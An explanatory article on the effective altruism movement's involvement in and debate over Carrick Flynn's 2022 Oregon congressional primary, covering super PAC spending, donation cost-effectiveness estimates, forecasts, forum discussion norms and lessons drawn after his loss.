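# The effective altruist debate over Carrick Flynn's 2022 campaign for Congress

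## What happened in the Oregon race, and what part did effective altruists play?

In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a researcher on AI governance and pandemic policy, ran for the US House of Representatives in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. He lost the Democratic primary on 17 May to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who received twice as many votes. Most of his financial support came from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Both men belonged to the effective altruism movement, whose ordinary members contributed a much smaller sum and a good deal of unpaid work.

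Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. The Economist's *America's costliest House race and the ideology that made it so* illustrated it with a choice between giving to the local soup kitchen and using the same money to save hundreds of children in Bangladesh. The movement became known for mosquito nets and deworming pills. By 2022 many members had also taken up "longtermism", which gives great weight to the far future and so to disasters that could cut it short, such as engineered pandemics or uncontrolled AI. Much of the argument about Flynn took place on the EA Forum, a public website where members debate and readers vote posts and comments up or down.

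### The candidate

Flynn grew up poor in Vernonia, a small Oregon town, and was homeless for a time after a flood destroyed his family's home. He attended the University of Oregon on a scholarship, then Yale Law School. VanderHart (2022) wrote in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district?* that Flynn then spent five years doing legal and human rights work abroad before holding posts at Oxford and Georgetown University. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Carrick Flynn* lists him as an affiliate of two research groups, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the second of which he helped to found.

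Flynn's backers cared most about his pandemic work. According to VanderHart, he began studying the subject in 2015 and helped write a policy that became part of a White House proposal. Congress then cut the plan from the 2021 infrastructure bill, which Flynn gave as a key reason for running. He presented a broader platform to voters, and his website put technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship above pandemics. He had moved back to Oregon in 2020 and had never held office.

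Bankman-Fried, then 30, ran the exchange FTX and had pledged to give away 99% of his lifetime earnings. Flynn said the two had never spoken, but they had acquaintances and institutions in common. Flynn's wife had worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, while Bankman-Fried was briefly its director of development. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabe ran Guarding Against Pandemics, an advocacy group that endorsed Flynn and had Sam as a major funder.

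### Two kinds of money

American law distinguishes between donations to a candidate and spending by outside groups, and the debate among effective altruists is hard to follow without that distinction. In 2022 one person could give a candidate at most $2,900 for the primary and $2,900 for the general election. Donors could give both sums at once, which is why Forum posts often mention $5,800. The candidate controls this money and can spend it on staff, travel, advertising and other campaign needs.

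A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on a race but may not give to a candidate or coordinate with one. Bankman-Fried could therefore fund unlimited advertising about Flynn, but he could give no more than any other donor to the campaign itself for expenses such as its manager's wages. A few days before the vote, Scott Alexander, a blogger whom many effective altruists read, wrote in *Open Thread 224* that Flynn could not use the super PAC's money himself and still needed direct donations. The Economist's reference to a $10.5 million "donation" from Bankman-Fried to Flynn is, strictly, a mistake, because such a gift would have been illegal.

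Matt West, an Intel engineer running against Flynn, doubted that the campaign and the super PAC had operated independently. In March he filed a complaint alleging that the super PAC had special access to the campaign's stock footage. Flynn's campaign denied it.

### From launch to vote

The seat was open because Oregon had gained a district after the 2020 census, one of seven new House districts nationwide, according to Ballotpedia's *Salinas wins Democratic primary for Oregon's 6th Congressional District* (2022). The new district runs from Portland's south-western suburbs past Salem and west to the Coast Range. Nine Democrats were on the ballot, including two sitting state legislators, a former county commissioner, a doctor, and two men who funded their own campaigns with cryptocurrency fortunes.

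Flynn announced his candidacy on 1 February. On 5 February Andrew Snyder-Beattie, his former boss at Oxford, published the first appeal on the EA Forum, "The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)". By then Snyder-Beattie was awarding biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement. He urged readers to give the legal maximum, arguing that Flynn in Congress might steer very large sums towards preventing pandemics. Flynn had raised $830,351 by 31 March, according to ProPublica's *Carrick Flynn For Oregon*, which compiles the campaign's filings with the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

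The super PAC Protect Our Future formed in January, promising to support candidates who took pandemic planning seriously. It made its first purchases for Flynn, worth $1.37 million, on 22 February, seventeen days after the appeal. It also backed candidates in other states. The itemised entries in ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* add up to about $5.8 million for television time on Flynn's behalf and $2.7 million for digital advertising. Most of the rest went on mail, radio and production. By late April, no other congressional candidate in the country had attracted even half as much outside spending as Flynn. Protect Our Future PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) records $23 million in gifts from Bankman-Fried by the end of April, out of total receipts of about $24.2 million.

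Flynn's rivals mostly kept their complaints quiet until 11 April, when news broke that House Majority PAC, a super PAC close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, was spending roughly $1 million on advertisements for him. The group exists to win seats from Republicans and does not usually take sides in primaries. Six of Flynn's opponents signed a joint statement condemning the spending, and the next day rivals held a joint event at the Marion County Democrats' office in Salem. The East Oregonian covered the event in *Democratic rivals say Oregon's new congressional district is not for sale*. Senator Jeff Merkley called the intervention "flat-out wrong". House Majority PAC replied that backing Flynn was a step towards a Democratic majority, but did not explain why.

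Opponents suspected a trade between Bankman-Fried and House Majority PAC. On 20 April, it became public that he had given the PAC $6 million. The timing gives reason for suspicion, but no one has produced evidence of an agreement.

BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, already supported Salinas and protested loudly at the move. It began spending on the race on 21 April, nine days after House Majority PAC's first payment, according to a commenter on Daniel Eth's *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* (2022) who went through the filings. Over the primary, BOLD PAC spent about as much on Salinas as House Majority PAC spent on Flynn.

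From 11 May, Protect Our Future also paid for advertisements attacking Salinas. Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire's Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022) noted that the committee had not previously attacked a candidate in any of the six races it had entered.

Voting ended on 17 May. Flynn conceded shortly before ten that night and offered to knock on doors for Salinas. He later gave her campaign the $2,900 maximum for the general election. The state's official *May 17, 2022, Primary Election Abstract of Votes* lists 26,101 votes for Salinas and 13,052 for Flynn, about 37% and 18% of the 70,979 cast. Reports from the day after the election, and most Forum posts, give the result as 38% to 19%, based on an incomplete count. Flynn came second in all five of the district's counties.

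### Who spent what

The following sums come from FEC filings and cover the primary alone. They are for Flynn's campaign and the groups discussed most in the debate.

| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | $10,452,690 | Supporting Flynn |
| Protect Our Future | $935,705 | Opposing Salinas |
| House Majority PAC | $939,477 | Supporting Flynn |
| Justice Unites Us | $846,581 | Canvassing for Flynn |
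| Flynn's campaign | $1,147,786 | All spending up to its closure in July |
| BOLD PAC | $1,028,301 | Supporting Salinas |

Journalists and Forum writers have published at least five different totals for spending on the race, and nearly all of them are correct for what they count. Protect Our Future spent $10.5 million in Flynn's favour, or $11.4 million including its attacks on Salinas. On election night Monahan, in *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas*, reported "more than $13 million", which matches the sum for all three super PACs on Flynn's side. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* also counted the campaign's own money and reached $14 million, or more than $1,200 a vote, though on the final count it was nearer $1,100. The largest total, $18.8 million, is the outside-spending figure in ProPublica's *Oregon's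 6th District House Race*. It includes spending by both parties' groups on the November general election but leaves out Justice Unites Us.

Justice Unites Us presented itself as a new national super PAC that would support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. By late May it had made a single independent expenditure, for Flynn, who is white. Justice Unites Us PAC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2022) shows that all $846,581 went to one Saint Louis firm for canvassing. Because the committee started spending only in April, it did not have to name its donor until 20 May, three days after the vote. The report it filed that day named Protect Our Care, a health care advocacy group, but when reporters called the group, it knew nothing about the donation. According to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn* (2022),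 Justice Unites Us filed a correction on 24 May, naming Protect Our Future as its only donor and calling the first entry a "typo". Protect Our Future PAC's own April report lists a matching contribution of $896,581.14 to Justice Unites Us on 1 April.

Voters in May saw what looked like three independent groups supporting Flynn. One was Bankman-Fried's super PAC, another was funded entirely by that super PAC, and the third had received $6 million from Bankman-Fried himself.

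### What EA members gave and did

It is harder to establish how much the rest of the movement gave, because FEC forms list donors' employers and occupations but not whether they are effective altruists. One Forum member, writing as votes were being counted, guessed that individual effective altruists had given Flynn's campaign about $900,000.

That would be nearly four-fifths of everything the campaign raised, and other evidence makes it believable. The vast majority of the money came from outside Oregon. Carol Greenough, a local Democratic organiser who commented under Eth's post, found some 450 contributions from other states in the FEC data, many of them at the $5,800 maximum, and fewer than ten from Oregonians outside Flynn's family. Salinas had more than 750 contributions from Oregonians. If all $900,000 came through those 450 gifts, the average was $2,000, which is plausible for donors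 whom Forum posts had urged to give the maximum. Several people commented under the first appeal that they had done so. Anyone who gave $5,800 had assigned half of it to the general election, which Flynn did not reach, so that half could not have helped him in the primary.

So EA members probably supplied most of the money that Flynn himself controlled, but only about 6% of all the money spent on his side. Whether the campaign was "EA-funded" in a wider sense depends on how one counts Bankman-Fried. He was a prominent effective altruist spending his fortune on one of the movement's causes, but he did so through a committee the Forum's readers had no say in.

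Members also gave time. The first appeal asked for people who could call voters or spend time in Oregon, and for anyone with campaign experience. Members who were neither American citizens nor permanent residents could not legally donate to Flynn, but they could volunteer. On 14 May, three days before the vote, another Forum post asked readers to say whether they had friends or relatives in the state. Members phoned voters, and some travelled from other states to knock on doors. One wrote in an online discussion of the article *The esoteric social movement behind this cycle's most expensive House race* that they had helped over the weekend. Such accounts show that members took part, but not how many. The volunteers worked alongside professionals. Protect Our Future spent about $112,000 on telephone calls to get Flynn's supporters to vote, and Justice Unites Us had hired canvassers.

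## Was the case for donating sound, and could people say it was not?

Months before Flynn entered the race, Rachel Shu published a post on the EA Forum arguing that ordinary members should consider giving to politicians. Members at the time spoke of a "funding overhang", meaning that the movement's largest backers had more money than they could easily find uses for, so another thousand dollars from a small donor achieved less than it once had. Shu argued that campaigns were an exception because contribution limits apply to billionaires and small donors alike. A candidate could also buy more advertising than a super PAC could with the same money. Broadcasters must offer candidates their lowest advertising rate in the 45 days before a primary, whereas super PACs often pay three to ten times as much for comparable slots. Journalists and other funders also treat early donations as a sign that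 a campaign is viable.

This is a reason to think that small donors have an edge over large ones in politics, but it doesn't show whether their money does more good there than at a charity. One critic made this point in a comment under the post and gave the example of GiveDirectly, which hands cash to poor households and could absorb hundreds of billions of dollars. A defender thought the critic was asking for too much rigour, and the critic replied that a rough sketch would have been enough. Shu had conceded that spending and winning are only loosely related. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $500 million of his own money on the 2020 Democratic presidential primary and lost.

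### Snyder-Beattie's two estimates

Andrew Snyder-Beattie supplied a rough sketch for Flynn in February 2022, in *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*. He began with what a donation would buy. The campaign wanted $1 million for the primary, enough to let it stop thinking about money. Snyder-Beattie had heard that candidates typically spend more than half their campaign time phoning people to ask for donations. He assumed that Flynn would reach the target eventually in any case, so that gifts from Forum readers would mainly buy back Flynn's time. Reaching it at once would free at least 250 hours, he reckoned, and those hours would raise Flynn's chance of winning by at least 2 percentage points. The price of a whole victory follows by division:

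$1,000,000 ÷ 0.02 = $50,000,000

On these figures, a $2,900 donation raised Flynn's chance of winning by about 1 in 17,000, so it was worth making if his election would do more good than $50 million in donations.

The 250 hours come to about two and a half a day between the post and the vote, which is believable. The 2 points are a guess, and Snyder-Beattie cited no other race to support it. Zach Stein-Perlman, a Forum member who followed elections closely, later made a much lower guess in the comments on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022). Stein-Perlman thought that in a race with this much money and an outsider candidate, an extra dollar might raise the chance of victory by one in 500 million, which would put the bar at $500 million. Snyder-Beattie slightly understated his own case in one respect. The campaign had already raised over $200,000, so the 2 points would have cost about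 $800,000, and the bar would have been $40 million.

His other estimate concerned what a victory was worth. The Biden administration had published a $65 billion plan to prevent pandemics, and Congress had funded almost none of it. Snyder-Beattie thought the plan had supporters in Congress but nobody desperate to pass it. Flynn had promised to make it a priority and to assign a full-time member of staff to the subject. Suppose his election created a 1-in-500 chance of eventually getting something as valuable as the whole plan:

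$65,000,000,000 ÷ 500 = $130,000,000

Snyder-Beattie added in a footnote that this overstates the value, because the last billions spent on a problem usually achieve less than the first. He doubted that the overstatement was more than tenfold, which gives a range of roughly $13 million to $130 million. He said he would prefer the 1-in-500 chance to a certain $10 million for biosecurity.

The $50 million bar falls inside that range. The plan alone justifies the donation only if diminishing returns cut its value by a factor of less than 2.6. Even the uncorrected figure is well below Stein-Perlman's bar of $500 million. A donor could still think a win worth more than $50 million because of what else Flynn might do in his career, but Snyder-Beattie gave no figure for that.

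He instead compared the $50 million bar with the federal budget. Congress had spent almost $5 trillion the previous year, 100,000 times as much, so he felt the bar should be easy to clear. The comparison proves little, because a representative has one of 435 votes in one of two chambers, and the benefit of electing Flynn depends on how differently the government would spend with him in the seat instead of another Democrat. In May a Forum commenter tried a more careful version. They credited the House with a quarter of the influence over $3.2 trillion of discretionary spending and gave Flynn an equal share of that, about $1.8 billion over two years. With some assumptions about how campaign money affects a candidate's vote, they estimated that each dollar donated would influence $51 of federal spending. But Salinas would have had the same $1.8 billion share, and the calculation left out what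 she would have done with it.

### Could a new member get the pandemic plan passed?

The most detailed objection to the second estimate came in July, after the primary. A Forum member posting as "iamasockpuppet" argued in *EA Shouldn’t Try to Exercise Direct Political Power* (2022) that donors had never asked why a Democratic House had not already passed a Democratic president's pandemic plan. Part of the reason was that the White House sent Congress its 2022 budget request in April 2021, five months before it published the plan. The 2023 request included the plan, but Flynn could not have taken a seat until January 2023, when most of the negotiations would be over.

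If the House had tried to pass the money as a separate bill, the likely obstacle would have been the Senate filibuster, a rule that lets a minority of senators block most legislation. Flynn would have had no influence there. In the House, he would probably have been in the minority, since the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Republicans an 87% chance of winning the chamber, and they won it that November. New members achieve little even in better circumstances. Of the 101 who entered the House in the last full Congress, iamasockpuppet counted only fourteen who were the main sponsor of a bill that passed.

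These facts weaken Snyder-Beattie's argument less than they first appear to, because he had written that Flynn could change little as a junior member and would have most of his impact years later. People who replied to the July post argued similarly. One pointed out that incumbents usually keep their seats and gain power with seniority, and another expected the Democrats to control the House, the Senate and the White House together again within about twenty years. The objection does not rule out a 1-in-500 chance spread over a career, though nobody gave evidence for that figure over 1 in 100 or 1 in 5,000.

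The objection is much stronger against donors who hoped for quick results. In May, one donor who had given the maximum guessed that electing Flynn would raise the chance of a $30 billion pandemic bill by perhaps 10 percentage points. That guess is fifty times the probability Snyder-Beattie used, and it is hard to reconcile with the Senate's rules or with how little new members usually get done.

An Oregonian posting as "_pk" raised a different objection, seeing little public evidence that Flynn was an expert on pandemics. One of his rivals, Kathleen Harder, was a doctor who had run the state medical board. _pk added that effective altruists could have funded a pandemic lobbying office for several years with the money already spent on the race. Another member replied that a representative's priorities matter more than expertise, because members of Congress can hire experts but must choose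 what to fight for in hard negotiations. Congress had recently cut pandemic funding despite some lobbying against the cuts. Neither Harder nor Salinas mentioned pandemic prevention on her campaign website.

This is a good answer on expertise, and it fits Snyder-Beattie's view that the plan lacked a determined champion more than it lacked supporters. It is less convincing on lobbying, because one failed effort does not show that a well-funded office would also have failed, and a single determined representative would have faced the same Senate.

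### How likely was he to win?

Forecasts in the comments on Snyder-Beattie's post differed widely from the start. Stein-Perlman put Flynn's chance of winning the primary at about 5%, unless the campaign had private information, such as a major endorsement on the way. Flynn was unknown in the district and had never held office, while several opponents had name recognition and local backing. Supporters gave estimates of at least 20%, 30% to 50%, and 40%. They pointed to his life story, campaign team and fundraising. He had reported raising $430,000 in his first ten days, against $174,000 for Salinas in two months.

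One commenter cited Cenk Uygur, the founder of a progressive online news network, as a precedent. Uygur moved to a Californian district in 2020, spent $1.7 million and took about 6% of the vote. The commenter asked whether anyone knew of a similar candidate who had won. The person who replied gave no example, but listed ways in which Flynn was better than Salinas, such as his advertisements and social media.

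Donating could be worthwhile even if Flynn was unlikely to win, because Snyder-Beattie's arithmetic depends on how much a donation changes the chance of winning. Stein-Perlman accepted this within three days, and wrote that donating was highly effective in expectation but that a fund for reducing long-term risks would be a better use of the money.

At the time, the polls seemed to favour the optimists. Willamette Week's *Cryptocurrency-Backed Democratic Congressional Candidate Carrick Flynn Leads Race, Opposing Campaign Poll Found* (2022) reported a late March survey of 400 likely voters, with Flynn on 18%, Salinas on 6% and 37% undecided. Matt West's campaign had commissioned the poll and released it hoping to attract outside help against Flynn. By early May Salinas led Flynn by 18% to 14%. Around then, the forecasting site Metaculus gave Flynn a 47% chance of winning, and the betting site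 PredictIt gave him and Salinas about 50% each.

Several members took these odds to mean that the race would be close enough for a few more calls or donations to decide it. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, Daniel Eth replied that the more obvious reading was that the race was very uncertain. There were few polls, and most respondents had not settled on either leading candidate.

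How much volunteers can change a candidate's chance of winning depends on how uncertain the forecast is. If forecasters expect a tie on average in two races, but their typical error is 2 points in the first and 15 in the second, a betting site would show even odds for both. Volunteers who improve the candidate's margin by 1 point would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 69% in the first race, but only to about 53% in the second, assuming a bell-shaped spread of outcomes. Flynn's race was much more like the second, and he lost by 13,049 votes.

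The odds may also have overstated Flynn's chances. One commenter under Eth's post suspected that many of the people forecasting the race on Metaculus also wanted him to win. Another found this suggestion frustrating, because anyone can say afterwards that good forecasters were wrong, and one result can't show whether they were.

On about 9 May a member published an appeal for volunteers and donations that called the race "quite tight". Its evidence was the early May poll, which showed a four-point gap and had a margin of error of 4 points either way. The appeal left out the poll's finding that 26% of voters had an unfavourable opinion of Flynn, compared with only 7% for Salinas. This finding was directly relevant to whether more advertising and calls would help him.

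The appeal also did not mention that Salinas's campaign had commissioned the poll, or that she led by 39% to 23% among people who had already voted. MacKenzie reported both facts in *Will candidate Carrick Flynn’s $8M do the trick?*, but cautioned that fewer than 10% of Democrats had returned their ballots. If the 591 people in the sample were typical, fewer than sixty of them had already voted, so the sixteen-point lead was weak evidence, though it pointed the same way as the unfavourable ratings.

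### Could people say so?

The top comment on Snyder-Beattie's post came from Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher. He warned that local media could easily pick up whatever people wrote about the race. He suggested that anyone with an "unintuitive idea" for helping Flynn might do better to keep it private, and that it would be sensible to think twice before posting about the race anywhere. He was right about the press, as The Hill, Willamette Week and the Washington Post all mentioned the Forum post in their coverage in late April.

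Oliver Habryka, who ran the discussion site LessWrong, objected to the combination of the post and the comment. He thought it obvious that community leaders would punish anyone who said something bad about Flynn, so he expected negative evidence to be "quite systematically filtered out". He also thought the post read like marketing. In his view, Flynn's hard childhood might help him with voters but gave Forum readers no evidence about whether he would be good in office, and Snyder-Beattie had presented it alongside his own experience of working with Flynn as if the two were the same kind of evidence. Habryka said he could not tell how the post would have differed for a candidate who was a poor fit for politics. He still thought Flynn would probably be far better than most members of Congress.

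Carey answered that he had not asked anyone to take a particular position. He said people were free to dispute Snyder-Beattie's claims, and that he wanted only basic cultural and political sensitivity. After a private conversation, Habryka agreed that he had read the comment as stronger than Carey intended. The worry about missing evidence remained, because it had never depended on Carey alone.

Habryka had also said it was probably an exaggeration that Flynn had saved "potentially thousands of lives" in India by removing an obstacle to a national vaccination programme. Snyder-Beattie admitted that he had not checked the claim thoroughly and promised to delete it if it proved unsupported. He and Habryka went through some documents together and concluded that it had enough support. The criticism had led to a proper check, as it should, but other readers got only a one-sentence conclusion without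 the reasoning.

After the vote, a member who had donated the maximum for the primary and phoned voters wrote under Eth's post that Habryka had been right. This volunteer had noticed the hostile local coverage, the lack of donors and volunteers from outside the movement, and the mostly negative comments on Oregon's Reddit pages, but had said nothing for fear of hurting Flynn's chances. Another member asked how staying silent about published news stories could have helped Flynn. The volunteer conceded that it made little sense and gave other reasons for the silence: nobody else was posting doubts, perhaps for a good reason; the betting odds presumably reflected the bad press already; and a careful critique would have taken effort and been awkward for someone working on the campaign.

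Habryka had predicted that people would keep quiet because they feared punishment. The volunteer kept quiet mostly out of loyalty and took other people's silence as a sign that there was little to say. Readers lose the same information either way, but a promise not to punish critics would not have brought out the volunteer's doubts.

The member who questioned the volunteer had a simpler explanation for the lack of criticism. Publishing a case against donating required time, good arguments, a motive and nerve, and this commenter thought nobody had the first three, so a lack of nerve wasn't what stopped anyone. The commenter argued that a well-argued post would have earned plenty of upvotes and that a nervous author could have used a pseudonym. After hearing from one person who had held back partly to avoid angering people and causing drama, the commenter gave "moderately" more weight to fear.

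Stein-Perlman's conduct also counts against the simpler explanation. Stein-Perlman, a member with relevant knowledge and a sceptical forecast, wrote in February of wider concerns about how the community chose its causes, and planned to share them after the primary. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* set out those concerns once the result was clear.

### How the group decided

Stein-Perlman thought donating had been "totally reasonable" but objected to how people had decided to do it. Prominent members announced maximum donations, others followed within a day of Snyder-Beattie's post, and hardly anyone discussed what an extra dollar would do. Nobody needs to spend weeks researching a $3,000 gift, but a community giving about $900,000 should expect more of itself. Stein-Perlman wanted people who publicly recommended a donation to offer at least a rough estimate of its effect and check that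 estimate with a few people who knew the field. Readers had also voted up some poor arguments for Flynn and voted down some good sceptical ones.

Several replies defended the process. Snyder-Beattie had published an estimate, which Stein-Perlman acknowledged but thought much too optimistic. People who worked on elections had advised the campaign's backers. The replies also argued that it was wrong to demand a "reasonable probability of success", because a small chance of a very large benefit can be worth paying for.

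The most informative reply came from a former Forum moderator whose recommendation Stein-Perlman had quoted. This donor had spoken to two members of the campaign team, read about the district and donated before Snyder-Beattie's post appeared. The donor regretted the wording of the recommendation and thought a prize for the best argument against donating would have been a good idea. The donor was disappointed by the votes on some of the sceptical comments, including _pk's, but did not believe that a solid argument against Flynn would have done much harm to its author's reputation.

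The same donor had not considered that a super PAC might spend millions on Flynn, and might not have given at all had they known that one was about to. Stein-Perlman was not surprised when it happened. Direct donations were still useful after Bankman-Fried's spending, because they could pay for things such as advertisements in which Flynn spoke to voters himself. But Snyder-Beattie had made his estimate for a campaign without that spending. A comment under the May appeal gave a rough estimate for a campaign with it. It was based on the assumptions that a $3,000 gift would raise Flynn's effective funding by 0.1%, allowing for the greater flexibility of small donors' money, and that doubling his funding would add 10 percentage points to his chance of winning. Those figures put the bar at $30 million, below Snyder-Beattie's, but the comment gave no evidence for either assumption. One commenter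 had heard that the movement's specialists in political data favored donating early on but later thought it was no longer worthwhile. If that is right, the May appeal went out after some of the best-informed people had privately changed their minds.

In *Coming Around To Political Donations*, Kaufman (2026) wrote that he read Shu's 2021 post, found it "weird but plausible", and read the case for Flynn a few months later. The case did not persuade him at first, but after many conversations he and his family donated six days later. On 26 June 2026, Shu disclosed in a comment on Kaufman's post that the 2021 post was groundwork for a later appeal like Snyder-Beattie's, written as part of "a coordinated political strategy" in which Shu played a minor role. In that comment, Shu did not name the other people involved or say whether Snyder-Beattie knew of the plan.

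The disclosure does not weaken the argument, because contribution limits and advertising rates are the same whoever points them out. The 2021 post had also linked to a sign-up form for political donors, which showed that somebody was organising. But someone who read the two posts a few months apart, as Kaufman did, had reason to think that two members had reached similar conclusions independently, when in fact Shu had written the first post with the second appeal in mind.

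## Why did Flynn lose, and what lessons were drawn?

Daniel Eth had donated the maximum to Flynn's campaign and urged others to do the same. In *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, posted on the EA Forum on 18 May 2022, the day after the vote, Eth argued that Flynn lost mostly because of handicaps that another candidate could avoid. Flynn had few political connections in the district, so local politicians fought him. He had little practice at talking like a politician and made damaging misstatements. He had also voted in only two of the previous thirty elections. His spokesperson responded in Willamette Week's *Carrick Flynn, Crypto-Backed Candidate in New Congressional District, Has Rarely Voted* (2022) that he had spent many years abroad and had voted a few weeks earlier in a county recall election.

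As far as Eth could tell, Flynn was the only one of the nine candidates who had grown up in Oregon. Opponents still portrayed him as an outsider because he had moved back only in 2020. Rivals who had moved to Oregon as adults and built local connections did not have this problem. Eth thought Flynn would probably have won if he had held local office first.

The link to cryptocurrency hurt Flynn more than Eth had expected. Bankman-Fried had also spent about $2 million on one other candidate and about $1 million on each of four more. Their opponents also called them tools of crypto, but these attacks mostly failed. All five had more political experience than Flynn, and Eth concluded that this made the difference. Eth doubted that voters react much more strongly to $10 million than to $2 million. One commenter replied that the share of a candidate's funding that comes from one donor matters more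 than the amount. Well-funded candidates rarely depend so heavily on one donor, the commenter argued, and the country's most expensive primary attracts national reporters. Flynn was both the least experienced of these candidates and by far the most heavily funded, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

Flynn's ties to effective altruism seemed to make no difference. He was publicly vegan, had spent years helping people in other countries, and had written about superintelligent AI with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Eth had heard effective altruists worry that any of this would sink a candidate, but Flynn's opponents ignored it. Rivals who could attack a crypto billionaire's money had little reason to explain longtermism to voters, so the race is weak evidence of how such ties would affect a candidate without Flynn's other problems.

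### How encouraging was second place?

Eth's boldest claim was that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have a decent chance, say above 20%, of winning a seat in Congress if they committed to a local community and practised speaking to voters. Flynn had come second of nine despite his handicaps, and Eth saw no comparably large advantage that was unique to Flynn.

Flynn did have one very large advantage, more than $12 million of outside spending in his favour. Bankman-Fried could have funded a few more candidates on that scale, but not a third of the movement's American members. Another commenter noticed that Eth stressed Flynn's second place and left out that he had half as many votes as the winner. In a primary with nine candidates, the average chance of winning the nomination is 11%, and the nominee must then win in November. Eth's guess therefore implies that nearly a third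 of members would be much stronger than the average candidate. The race supports the more modest claim that Flynn would have done better with years of local preparation.

Eth also thought the information gained might be worth more than the race had cost. Matthew Dahlhausen, another Forum member, answered that a ten-minute search for tips on running for Congress had turned up most of the same lessons. Others pointed out that the campaign's staff must have learned things no guide could have told them, such as how many members would make calls and how much money they would give. Dahlhausen was right about the published lessons. The private ones may have been valuable, but nobody tried to estimate their worth.

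### The view from the district

Carol Greenough co-chaired the county Democrats' campaign committee and led a local group that hosted a forum where Flynn spoke. She wrote that he "remained an enigma to the voters", even though an hour of television often contained three advertisements for him. His website credited him with directing a billion dollars to health programmes, and people asked her what he had actually done and with whom. He promised to defend women's reproductive rights but did not explain how. His hard childhood did not set him apart in a state where many people had recently lost a great deal to natural disasters. Salinas, by contrast, was in her third term as a legislator and had worked for four members of Congress.

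Greenough supported Salinas and donated more to her than to any previous campaign, so this account is not neutral. But people who sympathised with Flynn made the same complaint. Stein-Perlman called the campaign website "confusingly vague". Filan (2023), in *Podcast interview with Carrick Flynn*, remembered knowing little more during the campaign than that "he is against pandemics and would like to spend money" to stop them, even though Filan hosts a podcast on AI safety research and was far more likely than most Oregonians to have read about Flynn's ideas.

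Greenough was also surprised that Flynn's supporters had paid so little attention to his lack of local donors. But the volunteer who kept quiet until after the vote said one of their earlier worries was that only 2.5% of donations came from Oregon.

An Oregonian posting as _pk agreed with Eth's advice on experience and local ties but objected to treating them as matters of image. Someone who has lived in a district for years knows what is happening there and whom to call about a problem, and local office teaches a person how committees work. On this view, voters who preferred Salinas correctly judged that she was better prepared for the job. Eth and _pk would both tell the next candidate to spend years in local politics, but only _pk's argument gives that candidate's supporters a reason to ask whether an opponent might be the better representative.

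According to Greenough, Flynn did as well as he did only because so many candidates split the vote. The vote count supports this. The seven candidates other than Flynn and Salinas together received 31,826 votes, and Flynn would have needed about 70% of those voters to beat Salinas in a two-person race. His poor ratings in the early May poll give no reason to expect that he would have won that share.

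### Was BOLD PAC's entry bad luck?

Matthew Yglesias, a political columnist, thought Flynn could have won if circumstances had been only somewhat different. In a comment on Eth's post, he wrote that Salinas was BOLD PAC's only viable chance to add a Hispanic Democrat to the House that year. If Flynn's main rival had been a white legislator, or if BOLD PAC had seen four other good prospects, it might have decided not to compete with Bankman-Fried. Flynn's side would then have faced little opposing advertising. Yglesias concluded that effective altruists should back more candidates and spend less on each.

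_pk replied that BOLD PAC was reacting to Flynn's side, because it spent nothing until House Majority PAC had intervened against a Latina front-runner. _pk also rejected Yglesias's remark that the district was not heavily Hispanic. Hispanic people made up 17.4% of its voting-age citizens, the highest share in Oregon, though close to the national average.

"Luck" is a poor description, because House Majority PAC's intervention for Flynn provoked a public fight with BOLD PAC, the Hispanic caucus's own committee. BOLD PAC already supported Salinas, however, so the order of events doesn't prove that it would otherwise have stayed out. One commenter guessed that whoever arranged House Majority PAC's help for Flynn had not seen the risk.

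The margin is a bigger problem for Yglesias's argument. To account for all of it, BOLD PAC's $1 million would have had to move about 6,500 voters from Flynn to Salinas in under four weeks, equal to half of Flynn's total vote. Ryan Carey, the AI safety researcher who had advised caution about posting on the race, doubted that BOLD PAC could explain a two-to-one defeat. He estimated that each election cycle has only about fifty competitive open primaries, and expected many to include an opponent as strong as Salinas.

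### What did the money do?

Willamette Week divided all spending on each side by the votes received, which came to $1,217 a vote for Flynn and $101 for Salinas. A Forum post written during the count, *Carrick Flynn results and additional ideas for passing*, made a similar comparison and called the spending on Flynn 14 times less effective. Donors need to know how many votes their money added, and these ratios are a poor measure of that. Many people would have voted for Salinas without seeing an advertisement, whereas hardly anyone in the district had heard of Flynn.

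Nathan Young, a Forum member, tried to estimate this. Young took Flynn's chance of winning the primary to be 30%, based on a Metaculus forecast, and guessed that it would have been 5% without the money. The $13 million had then bought 25 percentage points. With an 80% chance of victory in November, the cost of one expected seat was:

$13,000,000 ÷ (0.25 × 0.80) = $65,000,000

Young gave the result as $60 million and thought the people involved would make the same bet again. Part of the bet's appeal was that other candidates might now support pandemic legislation in the hope of similar help. A commenter asked how valuable it would be to elect people who had taken up the cause out of self-interest.

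Another member, posting as Aleks_K, objected that Bankman-Fried had not faced a choice between spending $13 million and spending nothing. Spending $3 million might have raised Flynn's chance to between 25% and 28%, and $10 million to 29.9%. If those figures and Young's other assumptions hold, the first $3 million cost $16 million to $19 million per expected seat, while the remaining $10 million cost $250 million to $625 million. Young agreed that returns diminish and took this as good news, because $60 million spread over sixty races might then win more than one seat.

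The polls are consistent with Aleks_K's account. In the late March survey, after a month of advertising, Flynn had 18%. Protect Our Future kept buying advertisements for seven more weeks, and he finished with 18%, while Salinas went from 6% to 37%. The exact figures from one small survey aren't very reliable, but nothing in them suggests that the later millions won Flynn many votes.

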